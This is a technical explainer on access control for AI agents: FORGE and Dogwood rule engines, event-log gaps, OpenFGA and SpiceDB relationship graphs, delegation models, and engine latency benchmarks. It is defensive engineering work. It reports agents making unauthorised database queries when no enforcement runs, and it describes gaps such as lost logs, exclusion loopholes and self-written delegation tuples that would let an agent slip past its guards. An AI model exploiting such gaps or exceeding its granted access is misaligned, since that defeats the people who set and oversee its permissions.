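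When rules encode business procedures instead, enforcement can help the agent. Palumbo and colleagues translated the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into Datalog and tested three models that also had the policies in their prompts. Each refusal included an explanation, so the agent could correct its mistake. With enforcement, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro slipped from 82.5% to 81.0%.

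The test with several agents used a system that searches for links between drugs and illnesses. An agent was allowed to query a United States drug-label database only after a supervisor had approved that instance of the agent. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, none went through, because it blocked the early queries and the agents obtained approval before trying again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, and the average trial took 67.3 seconds with FORGE and 59.4 without it.

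With 32 agents running at once on the airline tasks, FORGE's median check took 0.72 milliseconds, as measured by the agent's software. On AgentDojo, the average run took 7.70 seconds with the argument-origin rules and 5.93 seconds without them. The extra time comes mainly from refusals and retries.

The guarantee depends on FORGE intercepting every relevant action and recording every relevant dependency. The guarantee does not cover raw network connections, for instance, or the text of the agent's final answer. *Tether* (2026), a newer engine that also keeps state, tries to cover some of what FORGE misses by running the agent in a sandbox and tracking its processes, files and network calls.

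### What the event log costs

Unlike a stateless engine, one whose rules depend on earlier calls needs a log of those calls, and its decisions are only as reliable as that log. According to InfoQ's summary of the conditions in Dogwood's repository, timestamps must be trustworthy, events must be authenticated, storage must be durable, and one customer's history must never mix with another's. Action names also have to stay the same. If a developer renames `issue_refund` to `refund_order`, a cap that adds up the old action will miss every new refund. The log also holds the arguments of past calls, which may include customers' personal data, so the company has to decide how long to keep it.

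AgentCore runs the log for its customers. According to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), agents cannot access the store that holds their history. Anyone who runs Dogwood independently has to build an equivalent. AWS described the interpreter it released in August as a tool for learning and testing, not for production. It has since announced a Dogwood Local Engine and Strands Box, an agent sandbox that uses Dogwood.

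Checks may also slow down as the log grows, because a condition might have to search more events. AgentCore limits this slowdown by allowing each engine at most 25 temporal policies, with up to three temporal operators each, and by preventing conditions from looking back more than 24 hours. It also reports the time spent on temporal policies separately, so a team can see whether long sessions are slowing its agent down.

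For organisations that chose Cedar for its proofs, the greater loss is analysis. InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated tools don't support temporal conditions, and that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) lists decidable policy comparison and a path to temporal policies among Cedar's attractions for NVIDIA's agent sandbox. A team using Dogwood can't currently have both for the same rule.

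Some analysis should still be possible, because a temporal condition reaches Cedar as an ordinary field, which a solver could treat as unknown. If the refund permit also contained `amount < 500`, and no other permit covered refunds, the solver could prove that no refund of $500 or more is allowed, whatever the history. But if no permit allowed `approve_refund`, the agent could never issue a refund, and the solver could not detect this. AgentCore records a denied call as an error rather than a response, so the required approval would never appear in the history.

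### Default deny when the history is missing

When events are missing from the log, the engine's decision depends on whether the condition needs an event to be present or absent. Suppose the log has lost its record of Alice's session, and a general permit for refunds and email stands behind each of the forbids:

| Rule | Decision when the events are missing |
|---|---|
| permit a refund if an approval is on record | deny |
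| forbid a refund unless an approval is on record | deny |
| permit a refund if the day's total is at most $5,000 | allow |
| forbid a refund if the day's total is over $5,000 | allow |
| forbid outside email after a confidential file | allow |

If the log of earlier calls is lost, approval rules are safe whether they are written as permits or forbids, because a refund can't go through without a recorded approval. Caps and leak rules are unsafe even if a forbid is rewritten as a permit, because the engine can't distinguish a lost log from a day on which nothing happened.

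If an AgentCore policy engine contains any temporal rule, a request without a session ID fails with an error. If a rule change ends a session, the next request in that session also fails. When agents call one another through a chain of gateways, AgentCore connects their histories with a token passed from one gateway to the next. If a company's own gateway in the middle of the chain doesn't forward the token, the temporal rules don't apply to the whole chain. AWS also states that these rules don't control requests between a gateway and an agent in different accounts or regions.

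FORGE has the same asymmetry. Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so under the leak rule an extra edge in the graph can only block more email, while a missing edge can let the contract leak. To reduce the risk, FORGE delays each decision until its policy engine has received every recorded event that the call depends on. This doesn't help if the software around the agent failed to record an event. A setting determines what happens to a call that no rule covers, and a leak rule of this kind normally runs with it set to allow.

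With Sapien, losing the history would put the agent back at the start of its pattern. It would have to list the transactions again before sending money, but it could then repeat a refund it had already paid.

An administrator can guard against an erased log, for example by permitting refunds only if the log contains an event from the start of the session. This check does not detect a single missing payment. For rules about money, the payment system's own ledger is a safer source than the log, and the gateway can read it and pass the data to the engine as a required field. If the ledger is unavailable, the gateway should refuse the refund.

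## Permissions as a graph of relationships

A rule about refunds can use facts from a payment ledger, but a rule for `read_document` depends on relationships: which folder an invoice is in, which group somebody shared that folder with, and who belongs to the group. OpenFGA and SpiceDB store these relationships in a form that Google published in 2019. *Zanzibar*, by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, describes the Google service that uses this form to control access to content in Drive, Calendar, YouTube and other products.

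### Tuples and rewrite rules

Zanzibar stores each relation as a tuple of the form `object#relation@user`. Three tuples connect Alice to an invoice:

```
group:finance#member@user:alice
folder:invoices#viewer@group:finance#member
document:inv-381#parent@folder:invoices
```

The first tuple makes Alice a member of Finance. The second has a set of users, `group:finance#member`, after the `@` instead of a person. This set includes everyone who is a member of Finance at the time of the check, so new members get access without a new tuple. Groups can also be nested by making one group's members belong to another group. The third tuple relates a document to a folder and grants nothing by itself.

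Rewrite rules turn such tuples into permissions. An administrator writes them once for each type of object. In the syntax of OpenFGA's *Configuration Language*, the rules for this example are:

```
type user

type group
  relations
    define member: [user, group#member]

type folder
  relations
    define viewer: [user, group#member]

type document
  relations
    define parent: [folder]
    define editor: [user, group#member]
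    define viewer: [user, group#member] or editor or viewer from parent
```

Square brackets list what may follow the `@` in a stored tuple. The last line gives a document three sources of viewers. The brackets cover people and groups that someone shared the document with directly. The word `editor` makes every editor a viewer, and `viewer from parent` follows the `parent` tuple to the folder and adds that folder's viewers.

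Rewrite rules let a company make every document's editors viewers without storing a separate tuple on each document. Pang and colleagues rejected per-document tuples because they waste space and make it hard to change the policy for all documents at once. With inheritance, sharing a folder of 10,000 invoices with another group takes one new tuple.

### How a check works

Without rewrite rules, the definition of a check has two cases. For a user U, an object o and a relation r:

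```
CHECK(U, o#r) is true if
    the tuple o#r@U exists,
 or some tuple o#r@o'#r' exists and CHECK(U, o'#r') is true
```

The second case is recursive. If a tuple grants access to a set of users, the service has to check whether U is in that set, which may itself contain other sets. Rewrite rules add these cases:

| Rule | The check on object o succeeds if |
|---|---|
| `s` | CHECK(U, o#s) succeeds |
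| `s from p` | some tuple o#p@o' exists and CHECK(U, o'#s) succeeds |
| `A or B` | A or B succeeds |
| `A and B` | A and B both succeed |
| `A but not B` | A succeeds and B fails |

Suppose Alice's agent calls `read_document` on the invoice, and the tool checks whether Alice is a viewer:

1. The service starts with CHECK(alice, document:inv-381#viewer). No tuple names Alice or a group as a viewer of the document itself.
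2. It tries `editor`. The invoice has no editors, so this also fails.
3. It tries `viewer from parent`. The `parent` tuple leads to the invoices folder, so the service runs CHECK(alice, folder:invoices#viewer).
4. No tuple names Alice as a viewer of the folder, but one names the members of Finance. The service runs CHECK(alice, group:finance#member).
5. The tuple for Alice's membership exists, so this check and the ones that depend on it succeed. The answer is allow.

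A real server runs such branches in parallel rather than one after another.

If Bob from Sales makes the same request, no branch leads to a matching tuple, so the service denies it. Default deny is built into the definition of a check, which succeeds only if the service finds a path. An empty store therefore denies everyone. An administrator can still undo this by adding a tuple that grants access to `user:*`. This wildcard covers every user, much like the Cedar permit that matched every call.

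If rules use only `or`, `and` and inheritance, a missing tuple can only reduce access, because it can break a path but can't create one. This doesn't hold for rules that use exclusion, where the missing tuple may be the one that denied access.

### A ban that leaves another way in

Exclusion, written `but not`, works like a forbid rule. In OpenFGA's *Blocklists*, members of a product team can edit a planning document, and the model defines `editor` as `[user, team#member] but not blocked`. When an administrator stores a tuple that blocks Carl, he loses edit access even though he is still on the team, while his colleague Becky can still edit the document.

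Like a Cedar forbid, the ban applies no matter how many paths lead to the `editor` relation. But it affects only the relation whose definition contains it and any relations that depend on that one.

Suppose invoice 381 pays back Alice's own expenses, so the company wants to keep her away from it. The administrator changes the document's rules:

```
define blocked: [user]
define editor:  [user, group#member] but not blocked
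define viewer:  [user, group#member] or editor or viewer from parent
```

The store also gets two new tuples, one that lets Finance edit the invoice and one that blocks Alice:

```
document:inv-381#editor@group:finance#member
document:inv-381#blocked@user:alice
```

If Alice's agent tries to edit the invoice, the service finds her in both Finance and `blocked`, and denies the request. If the agent tries to read it, the `editor` branch fails, but the path through the folder still grants access, as in the earlier trace.

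The repair is to put brackets around all the sources of viewers and exclude blocked users from the whole set:

```
define viewer: ([user, group#member] or editor or viewer from parent) but not blocked
```

This closes the gap for reading only. If another developer later adds `define can_share: viewer from parent`, Alice can share the invoice, because that rule goes straight to the folder. The table compares both versions with a Cedar forbid that covers every action when the principal is in the document's blocked group:

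| Alice's request | Ban in `editor` only | Ban in `editor` and `viewer` | Cedar forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | deny | deny | deny |
| Read | allow | deny | deny |
| Share, under the later rule | allow | allow | deny |

The same kind of gap can appear in SpiceDB, which writes exclusion as a minus sign. *Check it out #2* (2022), from SpiceDB's developer AuthZed, gives an example in which anyone may comment on a post unless banned. It defines `comment` as open to all users and `post_comment` as `comment - banned`. Tom is banned, so a check on `post_comment` fails, but a program that checked `comment` by mistake would let him post.

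Applications should therefore check only permissions that are meant to be checked, each with its own exclusion, and tests should try every permission as a blocked user. Bans must also reach the store, because if the tuple that blocks Alice is missing, the check allows her request. A Cedar forbid policy likewise fails to block a request when its data is missing.

### The agent as the user

The simplest model of an agent leaves it out of the graph. When Alice's agent calls a tool, the gateway checks `user:alice`. OpenFGA provides a model of MCP tools for this purpose, in which a tool's `can_call` relation accepts individual users, everyone who holds a role, or, for a public tool, all users. Alice's path to the refund tool runs through her group and its role:

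```
group:finance#member@user:alice
role:billing#assignee@group:finance#member
tool:issue_refund#can_call@role:billing#assignee
```

Roles keep this graph small. If Finance has 50 clerks who all need the same 20 tools, the company stores 50 membership tuples, one tuple that gives Finance a role, and 20 that give the role its tools. The total is 71 tuples, compared with 1,000 if the company connected every clerk directly to every tool.

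The drawback is that the agent can do everything Alice can. WorkOS, a company that sells identity software, used to recommend keys tied to a user for personal agents, but warned that if the user can issue refunds, the agent can too. Its newer product sets a separate limit for the agent and allows only actions that are within both that limit and the user's permissions.

### The agent as a principal of its own

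An administrator can instead add `agent` as a type and let agents appear wherever users can. OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals* does this for a software issue tracker. One tuple makes `agent:triage-bot` a member of a project, and the bot can then read that project and all its issues. It can't edit or delete them, because only an owner or an administrator can.

How much access a tuple grants depends on where it attaches. If the bot is the assignee of one issue, it can edit that issue but see no others. If it is a member of the whole organisation, it can read every project. Each of these grants takes one tuple, so the number of tuples is a poor measure of how much an agent can reach. OpenFGA recommends the narrowest grant that works and advises against `agent:*` in production.

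This arrangement suits an agent with a fixed job of its own, but it's a poor fit for an agent that many people share. *On-Behalf-Of* (van Leeuwen, 2026) points out that a shared agent holds the union of all its users' permissions. If the support agent serves both Finance and Sales, it needs access to both departments' files, so Bob could ask it for an invoice that he can't open himself.

### The agent as a delegate

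The gateway can prevent this by checking Bob and the agent separately and requiring both to have access, which limits access to the intersection of their permissions. OpenFGA can run both checks in one batch, but the gateway has to combine the results correctly.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, put delegation into the graph. A `delegatee` tuple records that Alice has delegated to an agent, and the agent can delegate to further agents in the same way. Each agent also works in a session, which belongs to a scope such as a department or project. For a folder f, the rule is:

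```
agents that may view f =
      agents with a session in the scope of f
  ∩   agents that a human viewer of f has delegated to,
      directly or through other agents
```

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets. Ibrahim and Li proved that adding these rules to an existing model doesn't change what any human can access. They also proved that an agent gets access only if some human has that permission, an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that human to the agent, and the agent has a session in the right scope. If Alice is the only such human and she withdraws her delegation, the agents further down the chain lose access too.

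The theorem guarantees that some authorised person delegated to the agent, but not that this person made the current request. Suppose Alice and Bob both delegate to the shared support agent, and the agent has a session in the Finance scope. If Bob asks it for Alice's invoice, the check passes because it names only the agent, and Alice's delegation satisfies it. A company can avoid this by giving each user's agent a separate identity or by also checking the user who made the request.

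Shared agents also complicate revocation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent path of authorisation remains. That is sensible for Alice's colleagues, who still need the agent, but Alice can't assume that withdrawing her own delegation cuts it off.

Ibrahim and Li's schema also differs from their example in a smaller way. In the example, an agent that reads documents has only a reading delegation, so a malicious instruction in a document can't make it change code. But the general schema derives permission to view and permission to edit from the same `delegatee` relation. If Alice can edit a folder, an agent she trusts only to read it could edit it too, unless the designer adds a condition, a separate relation or a separate scope.

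The security of these checks depends on who can write tuples. An agent that could write its own `delegatee` tuple could give itself access, and the check would correctly find the path. Ibrahim and Li therefore let only a dedicated component write tuples, after it verifies each fact.

### Tuples that last for one task

OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* makes the task itself the principal. A new task has no permissions. The application stores tuples for the tools it needs and deletes them when the task ends. A task can get permission to call a whole `tool` or only a `tool_resource`, which is one target of a tool, such as a single Slack channel or, for Alice, a single order. Each resource accepts tasks directly and also inherits the tasks that may call its tool:

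```
define can_call: [task] or can_call from tool
```

Suppose the application stores this tuple:

```
tool_resource:issue_refund/12345#can_call@task:381
```

Task 381 can now refund order 12345 but no other order. A tuple on `tool:issue_refund` would let it refund any order. The caller can supply the link between an order and the refund tool with the check, so the store doesn't have to hold a tuple for every order. OpenFGA calls this a contextual tuple and uses it for that check only.

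As it stands, any agent that presents the task's name could use the task's permissions. OpenFGA prevents this by defining `can_call` as `[task] and task from calling_agent`. The application stores which agent has the task, and the gateway supplies the calling agent's identity as a contextual tuple. If a different agent presents task 381, the check fails. The identity must come from a credential that the gateway has verified, not from text the language model wrote. The identity company Auth0 adds that the authorization model should also record the user, so that an agent working for one person can't use a task that another person created.

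In OpenFGA's example of a project management system, a task's permissions don't depend on those of the user who started it. A task with `write` access to a project can edit the project and all its tickets, even if that user has lost access. The application therefore has to check the user's access separately.

A grant can also expire, for example after ten minutes, or allow only a set number of calls. To enforce a call limit, the gateway has to keep the count and send it with each check. Parallel calls that carry the same count can therefore together exceed the limit, much as they can with a Dogwood cap that adds up responses.

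Users can extend grants beyond one task. "Allow this for this session" becomes a tuple covering all tasks in the session, and "always allow this" becomes one covering all the agent's tasks. The second choice turns a temporary grant into a standing one, so an application should make it harder to select by accident. For a sub-agent, the application can share the existing task or create a new task with fewer permissions.

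The four models place different demands on the store. The counts below are for one support agent that serves 50 clerks and handles 1,000 tasks a day, with three grants per task:

| Agent modelled as | Extra tuples | Shape of the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The user | none | unchanged |
| Its own principal | one per grant | same paths, with an agent at the end |
| A delegate | three per delegation, so 150 if each clerk delegates once | longer paths and an intersection |
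| A task | four per task, so 4,000 written and deleted each day | short paths that change constantly |

Ibrahim and Li's design uses three tuples per delegation to record the delegation, the agent's session and the session's scope. In their largest test, based on Google Drive, the agents' tuples raised the total from 766,600 to 786,300. In a smaller test based on Slack, they made the graph 35% larger. For task grants, reliable deletion matters more than the total number of tuples, because a grant without an expiry stays in force if the application crashes before deleting it.

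### The same permissions in Cedar

Cedar can express many of these relations. Its data consists of entities, such as users, groups and documents, which can have attributes and parents. A simplified rule for Alice's invoice is:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read_document", resource)
when { principal in resource.viewers ||
       principal in resource.folder.viewers };
```

Cedar's `in` operator follows parents through any number of levels, so it handles nested groups. The caller of an OpenFGA check supplies three names: Alice, `viewer` and the document. A Cedar caller must also supply the relevant part of the graph, which here is Alice's groups, the document's folder and the groups that can view each. If the caller leaves out Alice's membership of Finance, the permit rule doesn't match and she loses access. Leaving out her membership of a blocked group stops a forbid rule from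 matching, so she gains access.

OpenFGA's *Authorization Frameworks Comparison* (2025) builds the same document system in Cedar and OpenFGA. The Cedar version loads its data with a database query of more than thirty lines, which developers may have to rewrite when the policy changes. The OpenFGA version avoids that query, but the application has to keep a second store up to date.

The comparison comes from OpenFGA's own project, which overstates one of Cedar's limits by claiming that Cedar doesn't support recursive permissions, such as access inherited through nested folders. The rule above reaches only one folder up, but Cedar can follow a hierarchy of any depth if the developer structures the data for it and supplies all the levels. Cutler and colleagues, who designed Cedar, modelled nested folders by making each folder a parent of its contents. Their rule `resource in principal.ownedFolders`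 then covers a document at any depth below a folder that the user owns.

The comparison also shows, apparently by accident, an advantage of rewrite rules. In the OpenFGA version, the words `or editor` make every editor a viewer. The Cedar version has eleven permits that each list their actions, and the one for people with editing rights on a document lists editing and sharing but not viewing. An editor from outside the organisation could therefore change a document but not open it, unless the schema makes viewing part of editing or another rule allows viewing. The comparison nevertheless describes the two versions as equivalent.

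Some requirements are easier to express in Cedar and others in OpenFGA:

| Requirement | Cedar | OpenFGA |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds must be below $500 | one comparison | a condition on the grant, with the amount sent by the gateway |
| Alice shares an invoice with Bob | a change to the application's data | one new tuple |
| A folder's viewers can read everything below it | a hierarchy that the caller supplies | `viewer from parent` in the rules for folders and documents |
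| Suspended staff can do nothing | one forbid | an exclusion in every permission |
| Two of three managers must approve | one comparison, if the gateway supplies the count | a separate check before the application stores the grant |

Unlike the original Zanzibar, OpenFGA supports conditions on facts such as amounts or the time of day. Neither system's rules include a general way to count approvals, so Ibrahim and Li check approvals outside the graph.

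OpenFGA's *Policy Engines vs. Relationship Engines* reasonably distinguishes policy languages, which fit when the request already contains the facts, from relationship-based services, which fit when the facts are too numerous or change too often to send each time. It also notes that companies commonly use both. For Alice's agent, Cedar can check refund amounts at the gateway, while `read_document` queries OpenFGA about each file. If every call must first pass Cedar, one `forbid` rule for suspended staff also protects documents whose OpenFGA permissions don't exclude those staff.

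## What one check costs

If a company combines the two engines this way, Alice's agent waits for decisions from both Cedar and OpenFGA before it can read an invoice. How long OpenFGA takes depends on the shape of the graph between Alice and the invoice.

### Depth, width and database reads

In the earlier trace of Alice's check, the service had to find the invoice's folder before it could look up the folder's viewers. Every level of nesting adds a step like this. The steps have to happen in order, so extra servers don't help.

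Width is less of a problem for the person waiting. If 30 groups can view the invoice, the service may have to test all 30, but it can test them at the same time. Fan-out, the number of further lookups that one step sets off, therefore adds more to the database's workload than to the delay. It gets much worse when groups contain other groups. If every group has b subgroups and the nesting goes d levels deep, a search can reach this many groups:

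```
b + b² + ... + b^d
```

With ten subgroups per group and three levels, that is 1,110 groups.

The benchmarks AuthZed published for SpiceDB in May 2026 include a deep check, through a chain of 30 nested documents with access granted only at the top, and a wide check, on a document shared with 30 groups. With the data in a PostgreSQL database, SpiceDB's existing engine took 19.55 milliseconds for the deep check and 1.33 for the wide one. With the data in memory, it took 0.77 and 0.07 milliseconds. The deep check therefore took about 0.65 milliseconds per level with PostgreSQL and 0.03 in memory, so nearly all of its time with PostgreSQL was spent on database reads.

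Parallel reads still cause some delay, because the service may have to wait for the slowest. Pang and colleagues report that in Zanzibar, a read from the underlying database took 0.5 milliseconds at the median, and 95% of reads finished within 2 milliseconds. If a check makes 30 such reads at once and their delays are independent, the chance that at least one takes longer than 2 milliseconds is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

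Whether the service has to wait for that slow read depends on the operators in the rule:

| Rule | The service can stop early when |
|---|---|
| `A or B` | either part succeeds |
| `A and B` | either part fails |
| `A but not B` | A fails, or B succeeds |

Most of the rules for Alice's documents use `or`, so the engine can return an allow as soon as one path works, but it has to wait until every path has failed to return a denial. Auth0, which sells a hosted version of OpenFGA, confirms in its testing guide that denials take more work than allows. It adds that allows are far more common in practice, so a test with too many denials makes the service look slower than it is. But an agent that guesses at file names, or that an attacker has told to try every folder, would produce mostly denials.

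According to Auth0, the speed of a check, like the speed of a database, depends on the authorisation model, the tuples, the queries and how many answers come from a cache. The company recommends testing with realistic data, including a few organisations as large as the biggest real one and folders nested as deeply as real ones.

### Which end to start from

The service doesn't have to begin at the document. AuthZed's wide case has 10 documents, 100 groups and 1,000 users. Each document is shared with 30 groups, and each group has 20 members. Suppose the service has to decide whether Alice can view one of these documents:

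```
from the document:   30 groups to test, with 30 × 20 = 600 memberships
from Alice:          100 × 20 / 1,000 = 2 groups on average
```

The service can find Alice's two groups and check whether either is among the document's 30 groups, or it can start from the document, in which case it may have to check all 30 groups for her name.

Starting the search from the file is sometimes better than starting from the user. A support agent that serves the whole company might belong to 400 groups, while the file it tries to open is shared with only one. The service needs to know roughly how many groups are on each side before it chooses where to start.

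SpiceDB's new query planner makes this choice, much as a relational database decides the order in which to join tables. It can base the choice on general assumptions about fan-out or on past counts of the results each step returned. It also reorders the parts of a rule. For `or`, it first tries the part most likely to succeed, and for `and`, the part most likely to fail. If the request is about a robot, the planner drops any part of the rule that can lead only to human users.

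AuthZed compared the planner with the existing engine on four cases. The two-step case has fan-out twice in a row, from a document to organisations and from organisations to their groups. The set-operator case requires a user to be both a viewer of a file and an unbanned reader in its organisation. These are the times in microseconds (millionths of a second), with all data in memory:

| Case | Existing engine | Planner without statistics | Planner with statistics |
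|---|---|---|---|
| Wide: 30 groups | 72 | 771 | 57 |
| Two steps of fan-out | 138 | 11,175 | 182 |
| Deep: 30 levels | 772 | 70 | 70 |
| Set operators | 59 | 16 | 16 |

The most striking improvement, from 11,175 to 182 microseconds, is measured against a bad plan that starts from the wrong end. The existing engine, which AuthZed's developers have tuned by hand over the years, took 138 microseconds, so the planner was about a third slower. The planner's clear gains are in the deep and set-operator cases, where it didn't need statistics. When the fan-out is large, it depends heavily on good counts. Without them, it was about 80 times slower than the existing engine in the two-step case.

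The results look different with a real database. AuthZed ran the planner on PostgreSQL in two ways, either on a single server or passing parts of the search to other servers that could cache the results. The times here are in milliseconds, and the planner had statistics throughout:

| Case | Existing engine | Planner, one server | Planner, several servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide: 30 groups | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.56 |
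| Two steps of fan-out | 2.49 | 1.07 | 5.79 |
| Deep: 30 levels | 19.55 | 10.41 | 20.15 |
| Set operators | 1.34 | 0.70 | 2.49 |

On one server, the planner cut the time by roughly half or more, even in the two-step case. When it passed work to other servers, it was slower than the existing engine in all four cases. AuthZed acknowledges that the planner passes on too many small pieces of work and intends to fix this. For now, the planner helps companies that run SpiceDB on a single server or whose checks are hard to cache.

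### OpenFGA learns from its own delays

OpenFGA's planner times its own searches, rather than counting results, to learn which strategy is fastest in each part of the graph. Auth0's *Taming P99s in OpenFGA* explains that fixed rules for choosing a strategy worked for some customers but not others, because the best choice depends on both the authorization model and how the relationship tuples are distributed.

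The planner uses Thompson sampling, a statistical method for choosing between options while still learning how good they are. For each strategy, it keeps a range of plausible times instead of a single average. A choice takes four steps:

1. The planner sets aside strategies that can't handle this part of the graph.
2. It draws a random time from the range of each remaining strategy.
3. It runs the strategy with the shortest time drawn.
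4. It measures how long the search really took and updates that strategy's range.

A strategy with few measurements has a wide range of possible times, so the time drawn for it is sometimes short enough that the strategy gets tried. Reliably fast strategies are still chosen most of the time, because their ranges are narrow and cover short times.

The update is a weighted average. If the current estimate is μ, its weight is λ and the new measurement is x, then:

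```
new μ = (λ × μ + x) / (λ + 1)
new λ = λ + 1
```

Two other numbers track how much the times vary. The developers choose the starting values, so they can use what they already know. The general-purpose strategy starts at 50 milliseconds with a weight of 1, and one of the specialised strategies starts at 20 milliseconds with a weight of 10. If each then takes 75 milliseconds, the general-purpose estimate rises to 62.5 milliseconds and the specialised one only to 25.

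Peak p99 latency (the time within which 99% of requests finish) fell by 98%, to under 50 milliseconds, for some of the most complex models on Auth0's hosted service. That implies an earlier peak of up to about 2.5 seconds. Other customers saw smaller gains, which Auth0 doesn't quantify. For some of them, the planner settled on the old strategy, even though the new ones had been faster in tests before the release. Always using the new strategies would have slowed their checks.

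Auth0 also says that the planner adapts when a customer's data changes. Its published update rule should make this slow in a busy system, because λ grows with every check. After 10,000 measurements, a new one moves the estimate by only a ten-thousandth of the difference between the two. Unless the server periodically discards old measurements, a strategy that was good for months could stay in use long after it stopped being the best.

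### Many checks at once

The largest published measurements of a relationship-based service are still Zanzibar's, from one week in December 2018. The service stored more than two trillion tuples and ran on more than 10,000 servers. Checks peaked at about 4.2 million a second. For checks that servers could usually answer from a copy of the data in their own region, Pang and colleagues give these peak latencies:

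| Share of checks | Answered within about |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 ms |
| 95% | 11 ms |
| 99% | 20 ms |
| 99.9% | 93 ms |

Even a small share of slow checks can affect many searches. A Google Drive search can need tens to hundreds of checks because the service has to check every result before showing it. If each of 100 independent checks has a 1% chance of taking longer than 20 milliseconds, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The same would apply to `search_documents` if the tool checked each file it found.

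Those 100 checks also tend to require the same lookup. If all the files are shared with Finance, each check has to look up whether Alice is a member, so the database server that holds the group's tuples receives a burst of identical reads. Pang and colleagues call such points hot spots and found them the most critical obstacle to low latency and high availability.

Zanzibar's main remedy is a cache that the servers in a cluster share. The servers usually assign each check by its object, so checks on Finance go to the same server, which can reuse its earlier answers. A server can reuse an answer only for a check with the same timestamp. Zanzibar therefore rounds timestamps to a coarse step, such as one or ten seconds, so that more checks share one.

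Zanzibar merges duplicate requests because a burst of them can arrive before the cache holds the answer. The first request does the work, and identical ones wait for its result. On the servers that received internal checks, the cache answered 10% of them and merging handled another 12%. Together with similar savings on the sending side, this kept 500,000 internal requests a second from creating hot spots.

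When one part of an `or` succeeds, the server normally cancels the other parts to save work. With merging, however, another request may be waiting for one of those parts, and cancelling that part would leave the request without a result. Zanzibar now delays the cancellation if any request is waiting.

When a database read is unusually slow, Zanzibar sends the same read to a second copy of the database and uses whichever answer arrives first. This technique, called request hedging, helped about 1% of reads, or 200,000 a second. Zanzibar doesn't hedge whole checks because slow checks often need more work, and running them twice would add load where it is already heaviest. A separate index called Leopard handles groups with very deep or wide nesting.

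Zanzibar also limits each client application's processor time and number of simultaneous requests. A similar limit would stop an agent stuck in a loop from slowing down everyone else's checks. The gateway must then fail closed, denying any tool call it can't check, or an attacker could get past the rules by sending too many requests.

### Cedar, OpenFGA and Rego in 2024

Cutler and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of the two kinds of engine when they introduced Cedar. They wrote the permissions of three applications in Cedar, OpenFGA and Rego, and confirmed that all three engines gave the same answers. For each size of application, they generated 200 random sets of data and ran 500 requests against each.

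In the document-sharing application, modelled on Google Drive, the data grew from 5 to 50 each of users, groups, documents and folders. The number of links grew faster, because the generator created them in proportion to the number of possible pairs. The times are in microseconds:

| Engine | Median, 5 of each | Median, 50 of each | p99, 5 of each | p99, 50 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 | 5 | under 10 | under 10 |
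| OpenFGA | 89 | 219 | 283 | 3,012 |
| Rego | 76 | 676 | 391 | 1,933 |

Averaged over all sizes, Cedar's median check was 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA's, depending on the application, and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego's.

These timings don't show which engine is faster in use, because all the data was in memory and the timer started only after each engine had loaded it. That excludes most of what makes a relationship check slow. It also favours Cedar, which is designed to receive a list of every group and folder above each entity. With that list, Cedar can test whether Alice is in Finance by looking up one entry, however deep the nesting, but the application still has to fetch the memberships and build the list first.

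Rego's growth has a similar explanation. It has no built-in support for nested groups, so the policy searched the group structure during each request. Cutler and colleagues note that computing all memberships beforehand greatly improves Rego's scaling but moves part of the authorization logic out of the policy.

OpenFGA had a further disadvantage because it ran on its in-memory store, which its developers told Cutler and colleagues is mainly for debugging and had not been optimised. Using that store was still fairer than timing OpenFGA with a database while the others had none. The test also predates OpenFGA's planner, and its 50 documents represent a very small company. The test does show that evaluating a Cedar rule takes almost no time once the facts are available.

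Rego can also be fast if policies keep to a restricted style. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Performance* describes a "linear fragment" of the language that evaluates in nearly constant time, even as the number of rules grows. This fragment is meant for uses such as calls between internal services, where a decision may have to be made within about 1 millisecond.

A later test framework from Teleport, an access-control company, and the security firm Doyensec helps little in ranking the engines. Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* reports only whether each engine passed. In its test of set operations, Cedar passed with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 sets, while OpenFGA passed only with 1,000. Rego failed with 1,000 sets but passed with the two larger numbers, a pattern that scale does not easily explain. Teleport discourages such comparisons because nobody tuned the engines.

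### Skipping the rules that cannot match

Evaluating one rule is fast, but a large company may have thousands. Cedar uses policy slicing to avoid evaluating most of them. Cutler and colleagues proved that this selection step is safe.

The engine files each rule under a pair of names: the principal and the resource that the rule mentions, or "any" where it mentions none. When a request arrives, the engine lists the names that could match. If Alice is in Finance and asks for an invoice in the invoices folder, the lists are:

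```
principal:   Alice, Finance, any
resource:    the invoice, the folder, any
```

These make 3 × 3 = 9 pairs, so the engine does nine lookups, however many rules the company has. A principal with p groups above it and a resource with r folders above it give (p + 2) × (r + 2) pairs. Someone in 50 groups who opens a file five folders deep needs 364 lookups, so the method works best when there are few groups and few folders above the file.

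Slicing helps only if the rules name principals or resources. A rule such as "permit refunds below $500", which names neither, is filed under "any, any" and retrieved for every request. At an AgentCore gateway, the resource is always the gateway itself, so under this scheme only the principal could narrow the search.

Cutler and colleagues measured the gain from slicing on versions of two applications that store a separate rule for each grant, such as one that lets a particular team write to a particular repository. Slicing made these versions 10 to 18 times faster than the same rules unsliced. Compared with the ordinary versions, which have a few general rules and keep the grants in the data, the sliced version was about 18% faster for the GitHub model but 94% slower for the Google Drive model.

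*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes an engine without such an index, which reads the rules one after another. In the test, the matching rule came last, and the median time rose from 0.06 milliseconds with 10 rules to 3.1 with 1,000 and 17.2 with 5,000. At 5,000 rules, the slowest 5% of requests took more than 108 milliseconds.

### From microseconds to milliseconds

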